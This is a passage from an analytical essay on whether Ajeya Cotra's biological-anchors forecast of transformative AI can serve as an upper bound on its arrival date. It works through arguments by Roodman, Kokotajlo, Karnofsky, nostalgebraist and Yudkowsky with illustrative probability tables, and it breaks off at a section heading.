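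The independence assumption is also doubtful. A war or a loss of investment would delay both the giant network and most of its rivals. A shortage of data might delay the giant network but speed up its rivals, because researchers would have a reason to look for methods that need less data. So we can't tell the direction of the error without knowing which obstacle is likely to matter.

Forecasters can also include some obstacles in the model itself. One commenter on the draft pointed out that someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can still use Cotra's framework by shifting probability towards higher requirements and replacing the algorithmic trend with a trend in data gathering. Once F allows for delays from data, adjusting for them again would count them twice, and the remaining adjustment, for other routes, moves the estimate earlier. Two people with the same views about the world could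 therefore disagree about whether "the model's median" is a bound, because they had included different obstacles in the model.

Some of the simplifications bias the model in a known direction. Cotra expected researchers to get better at shortening horizons, so that a horizon of a few minutes would be more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She wrote that a more accurate model would give shorter horizons more probability over time. Hers keeps the relative weights of the anchors fixed, so its horizons for later years are more likely too long than too short. Her assumption that TAI won't come this century if it requires more compute than the evolution anchor is also conservative, as she says.

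These omissions support the upper-bound reading better than a general appeal to unknown routes does, because they are specific and Cotra accepts them. They aren't conclusive, since she may have underestimated the obstacles by just as much. Rose Hadshar notes that Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in August 2022, and Scott Alexander later wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that a timeline centred on the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. We'd expect an early revision toward shorter timelines if the model leaned late, though a best guess can also turn out to be wrong.

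In 2020 it was reasonable to treat the median as a central estimate mainly because nobody knew whether the adjustments, taken together, would make the date earlier or later. Karnofsky started from the report and arrived at a date of about 2060, but he knew several people whose own interpretations of it gave medians fifteen years away or less. Cotra thought that adjustments like these mattered less than the uncertainty within the model, where the compute requirement ranges over about 22 orders of magnitude. That may be true, but the median of a wide distribution can still be too early or too late.

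### Averaging the anchors or taking the cheapest

How a forecaster combines the anchors can also turn a best guess into a bound. Suppose one estimate of the compute requirement is 10^31 FLOP and another is 10^41, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. A forecaster could combine them in at least three ways.

| Method | Assumption | Combined median | Chance that 10^33 FLOP is enough |
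|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | One estimate is right, and each is equally likely to be | 10^36 | 38% |
| Take the cheaper route | Both routes work, with independent costs | 10^31 | 75% |
| Multiply the distributions | Both are independent measurements of one number | 10^36 | 8% |

Averaging makes sense when estimates are rival guesses at a single quantity. If the two estimates instead describe different ways of building TAI, and both ways work, a developer can choose the one that needs less compute. The probability of TAI by a given date is then at least as high as the more optimistic estimate, whereas an average can't be higher than that estimate. Averaging in this case therefore gives dates that are too late and a median that is closer to an upper bound.

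Cotra averages over anchors, and the weight on each is meant to be the chance that it correctly describes "the minimum required amount of computation" with 2020 methods. She interprets the anchors broadly, so any training run that used an amount of computation well within an anchor's range would count as that anchor working out, even if it looked nothing like her sketch of it. The weights should therefore already account for the route that needs the least computation, and taking the minimum again would count it twice. The argument that her probabilities are underestimates then has to rest on routes that don't involve such training runs, or on methods that nobody could have worked out within a few years of 2020.

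It is harder to say whether the weights achieve this. Cotra checks them in the right way, by asking how likely it is that the long-horizon anchor *or one requiring less compute* would work. But much of her discussion is about how plausible each anchor is by itself, and it would be easy to judge the anchors separately and then scale the probabilities to add up to 100%. That would average rival guesses instead of estimating the minimum compute required, so the estimate would be too high.

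David Roodman, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, objected to the averaging for a different reason. In an April 2020 review of an early draft, he argued that the anchors are conflicting estimates of the same quantity. A Bayesian with several uncertain measurements of one quantity would multiply the distributions together and rescale the result. Averaging them discards the information that they should agree. Roodman noted that when two estimates are far apart, multiplying can place the combined estimate in the gap between them, where both had low probability. In the table, this happens at 10^36 FLOP.

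Some readers of the review replied that Roodman had misunderstood what the anchors are. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are competing hypotheses about what the first transformative model will be like, and they can't both be true. Multiplying them would favor an intermediate answer that neither hypothesis supports. This objection seems right against the mechanical version of his proposal. Multiplication in this form also requires measurements with independent errors, but all six anchors share the same estimate of the brain's speed. If that estimate is too low, all six will tend to be too low.

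Roodman mainly wanted Cotra to look for the least implausible way to reconcile the anchors, rather than use the mechanical version. He ended up favouring a single model with two levels of training. The lower level is the training of one network, which corresponds to an animal learning during its life. The upper level is the search for a good design, which AI researchers carry out by experiment and evolution carried out by natural selection. The lifetime and evolution anchors are then compatible, because the lifetime anchor describes a single trial and the evolution anchor describes the whole search. The compute requirement depends on how many of evolution's trials researchers can skip.

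## 2021: The argument that an affordable brute-force route sets a ceiling

Cotra's report contains the argument for treating her median as a ceiling, although she didn't treat it as one. Two writers took the argument further in 2021. Daniel Kokotajlo asked how likely it was that a vast amount of computation would be enough for TAI. Holden Karnofsky asked what a reasonable person could believe about TAI arriving by 2036, 2060 and 2100, given how much computation would probably be affordable by then.

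### Four premises

The argument needs four premises about some year Y:

1. Known methods, applied at a large enough scale, would produce TAI.
2. By year Y, some developer can afford that scale.
3. By year Y, the developer also has the data, training environments and staff, and has had time to finish the training.
4. A developer in this position goes ahead, unless somebody has already built TAI more cheaply.

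If all four are true, TAI exists by year Y, even if nobody ever uses the brute-force route. Karnofsky thinks anyone is unlikely to use it. He expects narrow systems to prove useful first and to attract money, attention and data, which help developers make broader ones. Eventually, he expects, some combination of systems will automate enough of science to be transformative, without a single giant training run. The brute-force route still matters as a fallback, because developers could use it around year Y if nothing else had worked sooner.

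Cotra's target makes the first premise somewhat easier to accept. She told Filan she had in mind a "virtual human", a program that could do remote work about as well, cheaply and quickly as a person. She thought this would be enough to transform the economy but not quite necessary. Epoch AI adds that many of the methods behind the deep learning boom were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computation. So known methods can have more potential than small experiments suggest, though this doesn't show that they have enough for TAI.

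The third premise includes how long the training takes to run, even with many data points processed in parallel. Filan pointed out that a computer doing 10^20 FLOP per second would need about three centuries to perform 10^30 FLOP. In Cotra's example of a shorter run, a developer with 100 million data points processes 100,000 at once, which leaves 1,000 steps to run in sequence. Each step lasts at least as long as one data point. At human speed, the 1,000 steps therefore take about a year if a data point takes nine hours, and a thousand years if it takes a year.

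On the fourth premise, Cotra was confident that somebody would already have built TAI if it had been cheap, but she had no strong view either way if the price in 2020 had been $30 billion. A developer who could afford it might still hesitate, especially since nobody can be certain of the first premise before trying.

### A minimum for the probability

Let w be the chance that known methods would produce TAI with, say, 10^35 FLOP or less. Let s be the chance that, if they would, a developer can afford the computation, obtain everything else and finish the job by year Y. The chance of TAI by year Y is then

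P(Y) ≥ w × s

If w is 50% and s is 80% for 2050, the chance of TAI by 2050 is at least 40%. If another route has a 30% chance of succeeding by then in the other 60% of cases, it adds 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percentage points, for a total of 58%. This doesn't assume that the routes are independent, because the 30% is the chance given that the brute-force route has failed to produce TAI by 2050.

| w | s for 2050 | Minimum chance of TAI by 2050 | Total if other routes succeed in 30% of the remaining cases |
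|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 58% |
| 90% | 80% | 72% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 48% |
| 10% | 80% | 8% | 36% |

A minimum probability doesn't by itself set an upper bound on a date. At least a 40% chance of TAI by 2050 is compatible with TAI arriving in 2150 or never. We can call 2050 a soft upper bound in the first row only because the other routes raise the total probability above 50%. If w is 50%, the brute-force route alone can't exceed 50% in any year, since w × s never exceeds w.

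A forecaster can raise the minimum by counting more than one level of compute. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 10^35 FLOP is enough and a further 30% chance that the requirement lies between 10^35 and 10^39 FLOP. If s for the higher range is 10% by 2050, that range adds only 3 percentage points to the minimum. By 2100, s might be 95% for 10^35 FLOP and 80% for the higher range, which would make the minimum 47.5% + 24%, or about 72%. The very large estimates therefore matter mainly for dates late in the century.

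### Kokotajlo's trillionfold speed-up

Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) is about the size of w. He imagines that in 2016 a fairy makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. AlphaStar and GPT-3 each took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so developers in this scenario could use 10^35 FLOP for projects of that kind. He asks whether TAI would appear by the end of 2020 and describes five projects that might produce it.

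| Project | What developers build | How they use the computation |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | A version of AlphaStar the size of a human brain | About 10^34 FLOP on 30,000 video games, and more on text, images, video and conversation |
| Amp(GPT-7) | A successor to GPT-3 with 10^17 parameters, which splits tasks into parts and assigns them to copies of itself | About 10^34 FLOP on training, then an evolutionary search for the best way to organise the copies |
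| Crystal Nights | A virtual world in which artificial animals evolve | A full 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of Cotra's estimate for natural evolution |
| Skunkworks | Software that designs machines and tests them in simulation | A million times more computation per simulation, with 1,000 variants in each of 1,000 generations |
| Neuromorph | A simulated brain based on a scan, with the missing details filled in at random | 10^25 FLOP for each simulated year, with 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains |

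Kokotajlo thinks each of the five projects would probably lead to something transformative within five years. He puts the chance of TAI in this scenario at 90%, and says it would be 99% if he made no allowance for other people's views or for things he hasn't thought of. Cotra's distribution implies about 50%. Kokotajlo's estimate is higher because he can't describe a reasonably plausible world in which all five projects fail and so do others he hasn't thought of.

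Some of the projects look weaker on inspection. Kokotajlo isn't sure that Skunkworks would be a big deal. Crystal Nights needs a millionfold saving in compute over natural evolution. He suggests starting with large-brained animals, breeding directly for intelligence and letting parents pass on what they have learned, but he estimates the saving only for the first, at roughly one or two orders of magnitude. A reader noticed that the compute budget for Amp(GPT-7) seems to allow only one token (a word or piece of a word) for each request to a copy. At a more realistic 1,000 tokens, 10^35 FLOP would be enough for about 100 generations of the evolutionary search instead of 50,000.

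The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that nobody had yet done the equivalent of Neuromorph for a worm. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and Shah calculated that a small version of the search, with 100 generations of 100 worms each living for a day, would cost about $3. Kokotajlo replied that a worm may be harder to simulate per neuron, because evolution can specialise each of a few hundred neurons but not each of billions. Shah answered that even a hundredfold difference would raise the cost only to $300. Kokotajlo considers Neuromorph the least promising of the five but still gives it more than a 50% chance.

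Having five promising projects makes success nearly certain only if they would fail for different reasons. If each had an independent 50% chance, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. But if there is a 30% chance that all five lack the same essential ingredient, the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed 70%, however many similar projects we add. After talking to people who disagreed with him, Kokotajlo suggested one such shared cause of failure. He gave perhaps a 20% chance that networks would stop improving with scale within about six orders of magnitude, which would probably make both Amp(GPT-7) and OmegaStar fail.

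Kokotajlo's scenario also allows more experiments than Cotra's model. Everybody gets the faster computers, so ordinary research groups can run experiments of 10^32 FLOP. In Cotra's model, the first developer who can afford a run of 10^35 FLOP has only about four times that run's cost left for the rest of the project. Some of Kokotajlo's 90% may therefore come from experiments that nobody could pay for when the first such run became affordable. Real researchers would have decades, rather than the scenario's five years, to learn from smaller systems, but Cotra's model already counts those lessons as algorithmic progress.

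Even a partial shift towards Kokotajlo's answer can make the median about ten years earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives 10^35 FLOP an 80% chance of being enough instead of 50%. If she keeps the shape of Cotra's distribution below that point, she multiplies every probability there by 1.6, so an amount of computation that had a 30% chance of being enough now has a 48% chance. Cotra's model reaches 30% shortly after 2040, so the new median falls around then instead of around 2050. By around 2050, when 10^35 FLOP becomes affordable, the brute-force route would have an 80% chance of being affordable, which would make that year a fairly safe ceiling if the third and fourth premises are also likely.

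### Karnofsky's ranges

Karnofsky starts his essay on bounding by conceding most of the criticisms of Cotra's method. He agrees that developers almost certainly won't build TAI in the way the method describes, and that it leaves out factors anyone can name today. He contrasts it with a climate model, which is meant to include each major influence on temperature and so produce a best guess. He uses the biological anchors to set limits on what he finds reasonable to believe.

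| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with | Cotra's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | About 20% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | Over 50% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% | 78% |

He can see concrete scenarios in which the computation is affordable by 2036, and he thinks growing profits from AI could attract more investment and speed up progress. But every case he has heard for that date depends on several uncertain things going right. Tasks with long horizons would probably require too much computation, and fifteen years may be too short to assemble the data.

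By 2060 he expects developers to be "swimming in compute", able to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks where a single attempt is expensive. He links to Kokotajlo's essay for this intuition. Researchers would also have had about forty years to work on other obstacles, roughly the time between the Apple IIe, a personal computer of the early 1980s, and his essay. By 2100 a developer could afford to repeat all the computation in the evolution anchor. The eighty years until then are longer than the history of programmable digital computers.

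If Karnofsky were using Cotra's curve as a minimum, his own probabilities would be at least as high as the model's. They are lower for 2060 and 2100, and for 2036 he gives a lower bound that is half the model's figure. The third premise, which the curve mostly leaves out, could explain part of the difference. A 50% chance of having everything else ready by 2036 and an 85% chance by 2100 would give minimums of about 10% and 66%. But this would leave no probability for the other routes, which he thinks are how TAI will probably arrive.

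### A deduction for the burden of proof

Karnofsky gives another reason for his lower figures, at least for 2060. He would be "at least mildly surprised" if TAI had not arrived by then. By his usual standard, that means a 60–65% chance of TAI by that date, but he lowers this to 50% to account for the burden of proof.

He lowers the odds of TAI by 2060 from between 1.5:1 and 1.9:1 to 1:1. He doesn't say whether he lowered the odds for 2100 by the same factor. If he did, his 67% for that year would have started at 75–79%, a range that includes the 78% in Cotra's model.

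Whether the result is still a bound depends on which probability Karnofsky lowers. If someone lowers the minimum in the first row of the earlier table from 40% to 30%, in case she has overlooked a problem with the route, she still has a minimum, though a weaker one. But Karnofsky lowers his overall probability, which already includes other routes and his sense of how much can happen in forty years. Lowering it to 50% changes 2060 from a very soft upper bound to his central estimate.

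A forecaster can reasonably lower her answer because the claim is extraordinary, but not if she has already chosen a low w for that reason.

The ranges are still bounds of a kind, since Karnofsky finds it hard to see why anybody would go below 25% for 2060. But they bound what he considers reasonable disagreement, and they depend on the premises. Someone who thinks w is 10% and sees only a 10% chance of success by another route would end up below 20% even if she granted that s is 100%. To persuade her, Karnofsky would have to change her mind about what computation can do, because she already accepts that it will be abundant in 2060.

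### If computation stops getting cheaper

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model is just a complicated structure built around the assumption that Moore's Law will continue. Moore's Law is the long-running trend of putting more transistors on a chip, which has made computation steadily cheaper. If the trend continues, somebody can eventually afford even an extremely wasteful method, such as simulating evolution. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replied that this is one of many background assumptions, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date given those assumptions.

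The comparison with a meteor understates the model's weakness, because an early slowdown in chip progress is much more likely than a meteor strike. The model's single price forecast leaves out that possibility, so its probabilities that transformative AI will arrive by late dates are too high to serve as minimums.

Nostalgebraist tested how much the model's forecast depends on hardware progress. With hardware no better than today's, the model gave a 34% probability of transformative AI by 2100. The probability was 52% if computation became about 900 times cheaper and then stopped improving, and 78% with all the improvement Cotra forecast. The model isn't only a restatement of Moore's Law, since better algorithms still leave a substantial probability without it. But a forecaster who considered the three cases equally likely would get about 55%, a much weaker ceiling than 78%.

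*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* gives a specific reason why progress might stop. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes around 25 years to double. A leading factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion, or 0.02% of world output. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost 1% of annual world output by about 2047 and all of it by about 2080. Investors seem more likely to give up around the earlier date. At Cotra's rate, computation would be about 1,800 times cheaper in 2047 than in 2020, not far beyond the middle case in nostalgebraist's test.

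Earlier dates depend less on falling chip prices. In the crude calculation that put the medium-horizon anchor's crossing in about 2045, falling prices accounted for a third of the growth in effective compute. Without them, the crossing moves to about 2055, or later if spending reaches its limit first. Alexander, writing in 2026, also thought AGI was on track to arrive before Moore's Law broke down, in which case the objection would never be tested.

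### If the obstacle is data

Karnofsky himself raises the other objection, that data and training environments for some crucial tasks could be extremely hard to get. He adds that some tasks might not be learnable by trial and error at all.

An aerospace engineer commenting on Kokotajlo's essay gave the example of their own work, where many problems were hard to solve for lack of good experimental data, for instance on how propellant sloshes around a tank in zero gravity. Running the simulation with a million times more computation, as in Skunkworks, wouldn't show whether the simulated propellant moved correctly. The environments also take computing resources to run. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that storing text or running a simple Atari game needs few resources compared with simulating the surroundings in which animals evolved.

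Karnofsky replies that people would have decades to overcome the obstacles. Once computation is plentiful, whoever removes the next bottleneck can expect to profit. Companies that sell narrow AI systems will also collect data on how people work with them, and developers can train broader systems on that data.

This is fairly convincing for recordings of office work, simulators and expert feedback, because developers can buy more of them. It is less convincing where an attempt takes a year to produce a result, because a larger budget buys more attempts but doesn't make them finish sooner. It is also a much better defence of 2060 or 2100 than of 2036, as Karnofsky accepts. In the worked example, reducing s for 2050 from 80% to 50% lowers the minimum from 40% to 25% and the total from 58% to 48%, so 2050 is no longer even a soft upper bound. A later year might still be one, since s rises as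 people collect data and build environments.

Yudkowsky argued in December 2021, however, that known methods would probably level off before reaching TAI. If he is right, the first premise would be false even with extra time.

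## December 2021: The objection that the assumed architecture may not work at all

Yudkowsky's doubt that known methods would reach TAI was part of his broader argument that Cotra's whole method was unsound, which takes up most of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He discusses whether her estimate could at least serve as a ceiling only in one short exchange, and his answer depends on what he thinks determines when AI arrives.

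### Hardware, knowledge and the function between them

Yudkowsky objects to Cotra's date, as he did to Moravec's, because when AGI arrives depends on more than hardware. Let H(t) be the computing power available in year t, K(t) what researchers know about cognition and algorithms in that year, and R(K) the computing power AGI would require given that knowledge. AGI becomes possible in the first year when H(t) ≥ R(K(t)). Yudkowsky accepts that this will happen eventually, but he thinks we know almost nothing about R. Someone who knew H perfectly but could only guess at K and R couldn't say when AGI would arrive.

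He illustrates this with Moore's Law of Mad Science, a joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if aliens confirmed the law, we couldn't use it to predict when the Earth would be destroyed, because we don't know what the minimum is today.

Cotra's model allows for growing knowledge by steadily halving the compute requirement. Yudkowsky objects that the anchors give no information about R, and that a steady halving describes one method needing less compute over time, while real researchers change methods. He expects the makers of AGI to take "an algorithmically different approach" that uses computation in some other way, rather than to run ten trillion rounds of training on a network with 300 trillion parameters, just more efficiently than in 2021. He also doubts that old methods with a modest amount of extra computation could match modern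 ones, which is a testable claim.

### Computation compared with energy

Yudkowsky thinks that forecasting AGI from the brain's computation is the same mistake as forecasting it from the brain's power use. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. That forecast sounds absurd because we know roughly how a body turns food into nerve impulses and how a chip uses electricity, and we can see that the two processes have little in common. But we don't know how the brain uses computation or how the first AGI will. As Yudkowsky puts it, "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". He thinks anyone who learned the details would drop the comparison between the brain's computation and an AGI's, so we may as well drop it now.

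The example also counts against using biology to set an upper bound. Early electronic computers drew far more than 20 watts and weren't intelligent, so 20 watts would have been wrong as an upper bound as well as a best guess.

Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if power behaved the way computation does. AI would have to improve systematically as it used more power, show roughly insect-like abilities at insect-like levels of power, and begin to succeed at vision and speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. There would also have to be no better measure available, and he thinks computation is a better one. Another reader questioned whether the key and the lock are unrelated, since AI researchers know about brains and have deliberately borrowed from them.

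These replies seem to show that the brain's computation is some evidence, but they don't justify a particular amount of training computation. Most of the support comes from the observed link between computation and ability, which someone could use without mentioning biology.

### Why Yudkowsky called the estimate too high

Yudkowsky also says that Cotra's estimate is a directional overestimate, meaning that one could tell in advance that it was more likely to be too high than too low. His main reason is that knowledge is rarely lost and AI researchers look for more efficient methods, so the most efficient known way of doing something tends to improve. He gives the example of mixture-of-experts, a technique for training smaller networks separately and combining them. He didn't expect it to be the next big step, but he thought that something like it would be found by 2050.

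Yudkowsky is also confident that AGI could in principle use less computation than a brain. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can perform only about 100 steps in sequence in the time it takes to recognise a face. It compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A chip can perform billions of steps one after another, and a fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one much more easily than the reverse. Yudkowsky adds that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows, though a commenter disputed this figure. Even if he is right about all of this, it shows only that there is a design that needs less computation, which somebody would still have to find.

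For readers who insist on biology, Yudkowsky describes progress as movement along a scale, from the compute needed to repeat evolution down to the compute needed to run one brain. In 1960, researchers with an unlimited computer might have had to rerun evolution on it to get AGI. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that developers now use in training, lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, and later discoveries should lower it further. Yudkowsky calls this "nothing but a clever argument" for people whose errors he can't all correct. Kokotajlo replied that Cotra's model already works this way, since it puts most of its probability between the lifetime and evolution anchors and includes a rate at which the requirement falls. He thought her rate was too slow, though, because it covers routine improvements but not the important ideas that arrive about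 once a decade.

In the dialogue, a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy challenges this argument with a historical case, asking why the same reasoning wouldn't have told Moravec in 1988 to expect AI *before* 2010. Yudkowsky gives the objection some weight. He reasoned in much this way as a teenager and once wore a T-shirt that said "Singularity 2005". He answers that Moravec's number overestimated the minimum computation needed, but was useless for predicting when AI would arrive because nobody knew when the necessary knowledge would.

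That answer is reasonable, but if overestimating the computation doesn't imply that Moravec's date was too late, it doesn't imply that Cotra's is either. *Biological Anchors* points out that the next paradigm might need more computation than deep learning (the training of large, many-layered neural networks), just as deep learning needs more than the methods Moravec had in mind. Yudkowsky says Moravec's date was too early, so he has to explain why Cotra's should be too late.

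### The reply to the soft upper bound

The Open Philanthropy character then asks whether the calculation at least gives a soft upper bound on the computation needed for human-level intelligence and, if so, how it can be uninformative about that amount.

Yudkowsky answers that this assumes the architecture can produce human intelligence at all, which he considers probably false. He mostly suspects that if developers scaled the exact GPT architecture up to what Cotra calculates as brain size and trained it with the gradient descent methods of the time, its error on the training task would level off not far beyond GPT-3. He guesses that it would behave like GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and not much better. That guess can be checked against later models, but the objection doesn't depend on the exact level.

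An invented example shows how levelling off would remove the ceiling. Two designs both score 40 on some scale of ability, and TAI needs 90. Each tenfold increase in computation closes half the remaining distance to a limit of 60 for design A, and an eighth of the remaining distance to a limit of 120 for design B.

| Tenfold increases in computation | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
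| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 55 | 59 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 92.5 |

Design B passes 90 on the eighth increase, so it needs about 10^8 times the starting compute to reach TAI. Design A never passes 60, so no amount of compute would be enough. The two look identical after one increase, and a noisy test might not tell them apart after two. A forecaster who assumed design B would calculate a plausible date whichever design she actually had.

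Errors also can't be expected to cancel out if one of them is infinite. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) makes this point using Fermi estimation, which multiplies several rough guesses together. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of less than five. But if one guess is wrong by an infinite factor, accuracy in the other four won't help. Cotra allowed for this by giving 10% weight to the possibility that none of her anchors would be enough. Yudkowsky thought failure was more likely than not, at least for the exact GPT design.

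Yudkowsky cites support vector machines, an older technique for sorting data into categories, as a method that stopped improving. He says they were never going to become AGI because adding more computation didn't keep making their answers better. Deep learning looked more promising by that test than anything before it. He grants that it seemed able to use more computation without an obvious limit "(yet)".

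He also suggests that the first AGI might contain an important part that isn't a neural network, in which case Cotra's estimates of parameters and training examples may not describe it. This is a fair objection to using her median as a best guess. It weakens the case for a latest likely date much less, because that date doesn't depend on anyone building AGI the way she assumes. Karnofsky complained that most of the dialogue makes this mistake by attacking a prediction that developers will use modern deep learning.

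### The dilemma

The Open Philanthropy character now notices a tension between two of Yudkowsky's claims, that the estimate isn't a ceiling and that it is predictably too late. If the assumed route, or something very like it, would work for about the estimated amount of computation, the estimate is a ceiling, and it is also predictably too late because people will probably find a method that needs less computation first. If the route might instead need vastly more computation or never work, the estimate is neither a ceiling nor predictably too late.

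The tension is real because Yudkowsky's main argument for the direction of the error is that the most efficient known method keeps needing less compute. That implies Cotra's figure is too high only if her figure is for a method that works. Suppose she estimates 10^34 FLOP for a giant network, but the network would stall, and the most efficient method that works in 2021 is a rerun of evolution at 10^41 FLOP. If thirty years of discoveries then cut the compute needed by a factor of 100,000, it is still 10^36 FLOP, a hundred times her estimate. Her figure would have been too low all along, even though knowledge advanced as Yudkowsky said it would.

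Yudkowsky concedes in the dialogue that "there's some justice to that" and revises his position. He says that the biological estimate is a trick that never works, and that we can learn very little from it about when AGI will arrive. He separately thinks, based on his own model of the world, that Cotra's dates are too late.

Yudkowsky gave this version again in a December 2025 post and discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He summarised his old reply to Cotra as saying that neither of them knew, that her premises were clearly false, and that if she insisted on a direction of error, her timelines were too long. He thought it was fair to ask for a direction. Someone whose best guess is called invalid can reasonably ask which way it is wrong.

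### Testing the revised position with numbers

The revised position is consistent, as the probability formula from Kokotajlo's and Karnofsky's side of the argument shows. Let w again be the chance that the brute-force route would work, and keep the 80% chance that, if it would, developers complete it by 2050. Let r be the chance that some other route produces TAI by 2050 if the brute-force route hasn't. The total chance of TAI by 2050 is then 0.8w + (1 − 0.8w)r.

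| w | Minimum from the brute-force route | Total if r is 10% | Total if r is 30% | Total if r is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 17% | 36% | 82% |
| 50% | 40% | 46% | 58% | 88% |
| 90% | 72% | 75% | 80% | 94% |

Someone with Yudkowsky's doubts might set w at only 10%, which lowers the minimum probability of TAI by 2050 to 8%, too low to be useful as a ceiling on the date. If she also gives other routes an 80% chance, her overall probability of TAI by 2050 is still 82%. These numbers are illustrative, since Yudkowsky gave none, but they are consistent with each other.

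Cotra's model gives a 47% chance of TAI by 2050. Yudkowsky would accept that figure as a minimum, but only because his own forecast is higher, at 82%. He would accept a 47% picked at random for the same reason. So he can agree that TAI will probably come before 2050 and still deny that Cotra's report gives anyone a reason to think so.

Defending a high r is the difficult part. With w at 10%, r has to exceed about 46% for TAI by 2050 to be more likely than not. Yudkowsky's arguments about inefficient brains and accumulating knowledge make it likely that routes needing less compute exist, but he admits he knows far less about how fast knowledge accumulates than about what is possible in principle. He thinks that if gradient descent does produce AGI, it will probably be because the world ended before about 2040, and he puts three question marks after the date.

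In Astral Codex Ten's charitable reconstruction of the objection, people would be working hard on new paradigms, so if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, they would probably find something better first. AI would arrive early either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it. In 2026, Alexander thought this reasoning had been about right, although the new paradigm hadn't appeared.

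The either/or argument is weakest if giant networks stall, which is the case that matters for r. A stall would be evidence that intelligence is harder to build than many researchers hoped, and some investors may leave. The 80% estimate has to account for both effects. A forecaster who thinks of r as the chance of a breakthrough in a field that is otherwise doing well will set it too high.

### How close to GPT does the route have to stay?

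Like Yudkowsky, Karnofsky didn't think the *exact* GPT architecture would produce TAI, but he thought something not too far from it would be a strong contender. Yudkowsky had called one claim tentative and probably false, and Karnofsky called a slightly modified version of it "tentative and probably true". He thought that enough computation for this extremely brute-force method, together with decades to produce innovations and training environments, does give something of a soft upper bound.

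Part of this disagreement is about what counts as the route. One person could consistently give the exact 2021 design a 10% chance of working and a version with a few years of modifications a 50% chance. In the table, those chances correspond to minimums of 8% and 40%. Cotra interpreted her anchors broadly, and her compute requirement allows researchers a few years to experiment, so the modified version is the relevant one for her model. Yudkowsky's prediction about GPT was narrower than the premise he needed to refute. He presumably doubted the broader premise too, since he says he doesn't believe Cotra's figures for network size or the number of training updates, but he gives less argument for that doubt.

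Karnofsky's version has a weakness too. Each further decade of innovation he allows makes the ceiling more likely to hold but less dependent on computation. With enough new ideas, the "slightly modified" route becomes one of the other routes, which could require any amount of computation. The two men might also classify the same discovery differently. Yudkowsky says a version of mixture-of-experts that really worked would still be deep learning, but could make Cotra's calculation obsolete if it saved enough computation. Karnofsky could call it a modest improvement to the route he had in mind, and they would still disagree about whether the original compute figure had been informative.

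Karnofsky was also more sceptical than Yudkowsky that a new paradigm would replace deep learning. Deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he suspected that earlier paradigm changes had been more frequent because there was less progress to interrupt. He thought it was wrong to expect with any confidence that a new paradigm would dominate by 2040. The two positions are close to opposite corners of the table. With w at 90% and r at 10%, the chance of TAI by 2050 is 75%, not far from the 82% in the other corner, so we can't tell from somebody's date alone whether they believe in the brute-force route.

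### Kokotajlo and Shimi on the dilemma

Kokotajlo thought the Open Philanthropy character was "totally right" to make Yudkowsky choose, and he himself chose the option in which the route works. He regarded the requirement for the long-horizon anchor, and probably the medium-horizon one, as a soft upper bound, so he saw Cotra's distribution as both an upper bound and too late. He also had trouble believing that AI in 2040 would still look like the giant networks in her model. He argued that if current methods had a 50% chance of working, significantly better ones should have a chance well above that.

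Adam Shimi replied that this missed Yudkowsky's point. Shimi read the revised position as two separate judgements: that the method is a misguided way to think about the question, and that its output happens to be later than that of Yudkowsky's own model. The first judgement rests on a general argument that you can't turn a forecast of computation into a date for AGI without knowing how computation turns into AGI. If you knew that, you would nearly know how to build it, and AGI would be very close. So a forecast made decades in advance can't contain the information it needs.

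Kokotajlo accepted this as a reading of Yudkowsky but disagreed with the first judgement. He saw the objection as a reason to adjust Cotra's framework rather than abandon it. He no longer used her six anchors directly, but entered his own distribution over orders of magnitude of computation, informed partly by the anchors. Shimi answered that this still required knowing how much computation AGI needs, which Yudkowsky had said nobody could estimate.

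Shimi's argument works better against a precise estimate than against a ceiling. People can sometimes know that a wasteful method would work without knowing a good one. For example, someone who has forgotten the combination to a three-digit lock knows that trying all 1,000 combinations will open it. But they know this because they understand how the lock works, and the architecture objection is that nobody had comparable knowledge about giant neural networks. Setting even a soft ceiling therefore takes some understanding of how the method works, though less than designing the system would.

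The two sides returned to this in the 2025 discussion. Kokotajlo said that he had changed each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first, if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050 equally well. Kokotajlo answered in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that he thought working with the model had changed his intuitions, although he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. The exchange shows that two people can both use the framework and disagree by twenty years, so a reader who wants a latest likely date has to examine the inputs. It doesn't settle whether the framework is useful.

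### Humbali and the pull towards 2050

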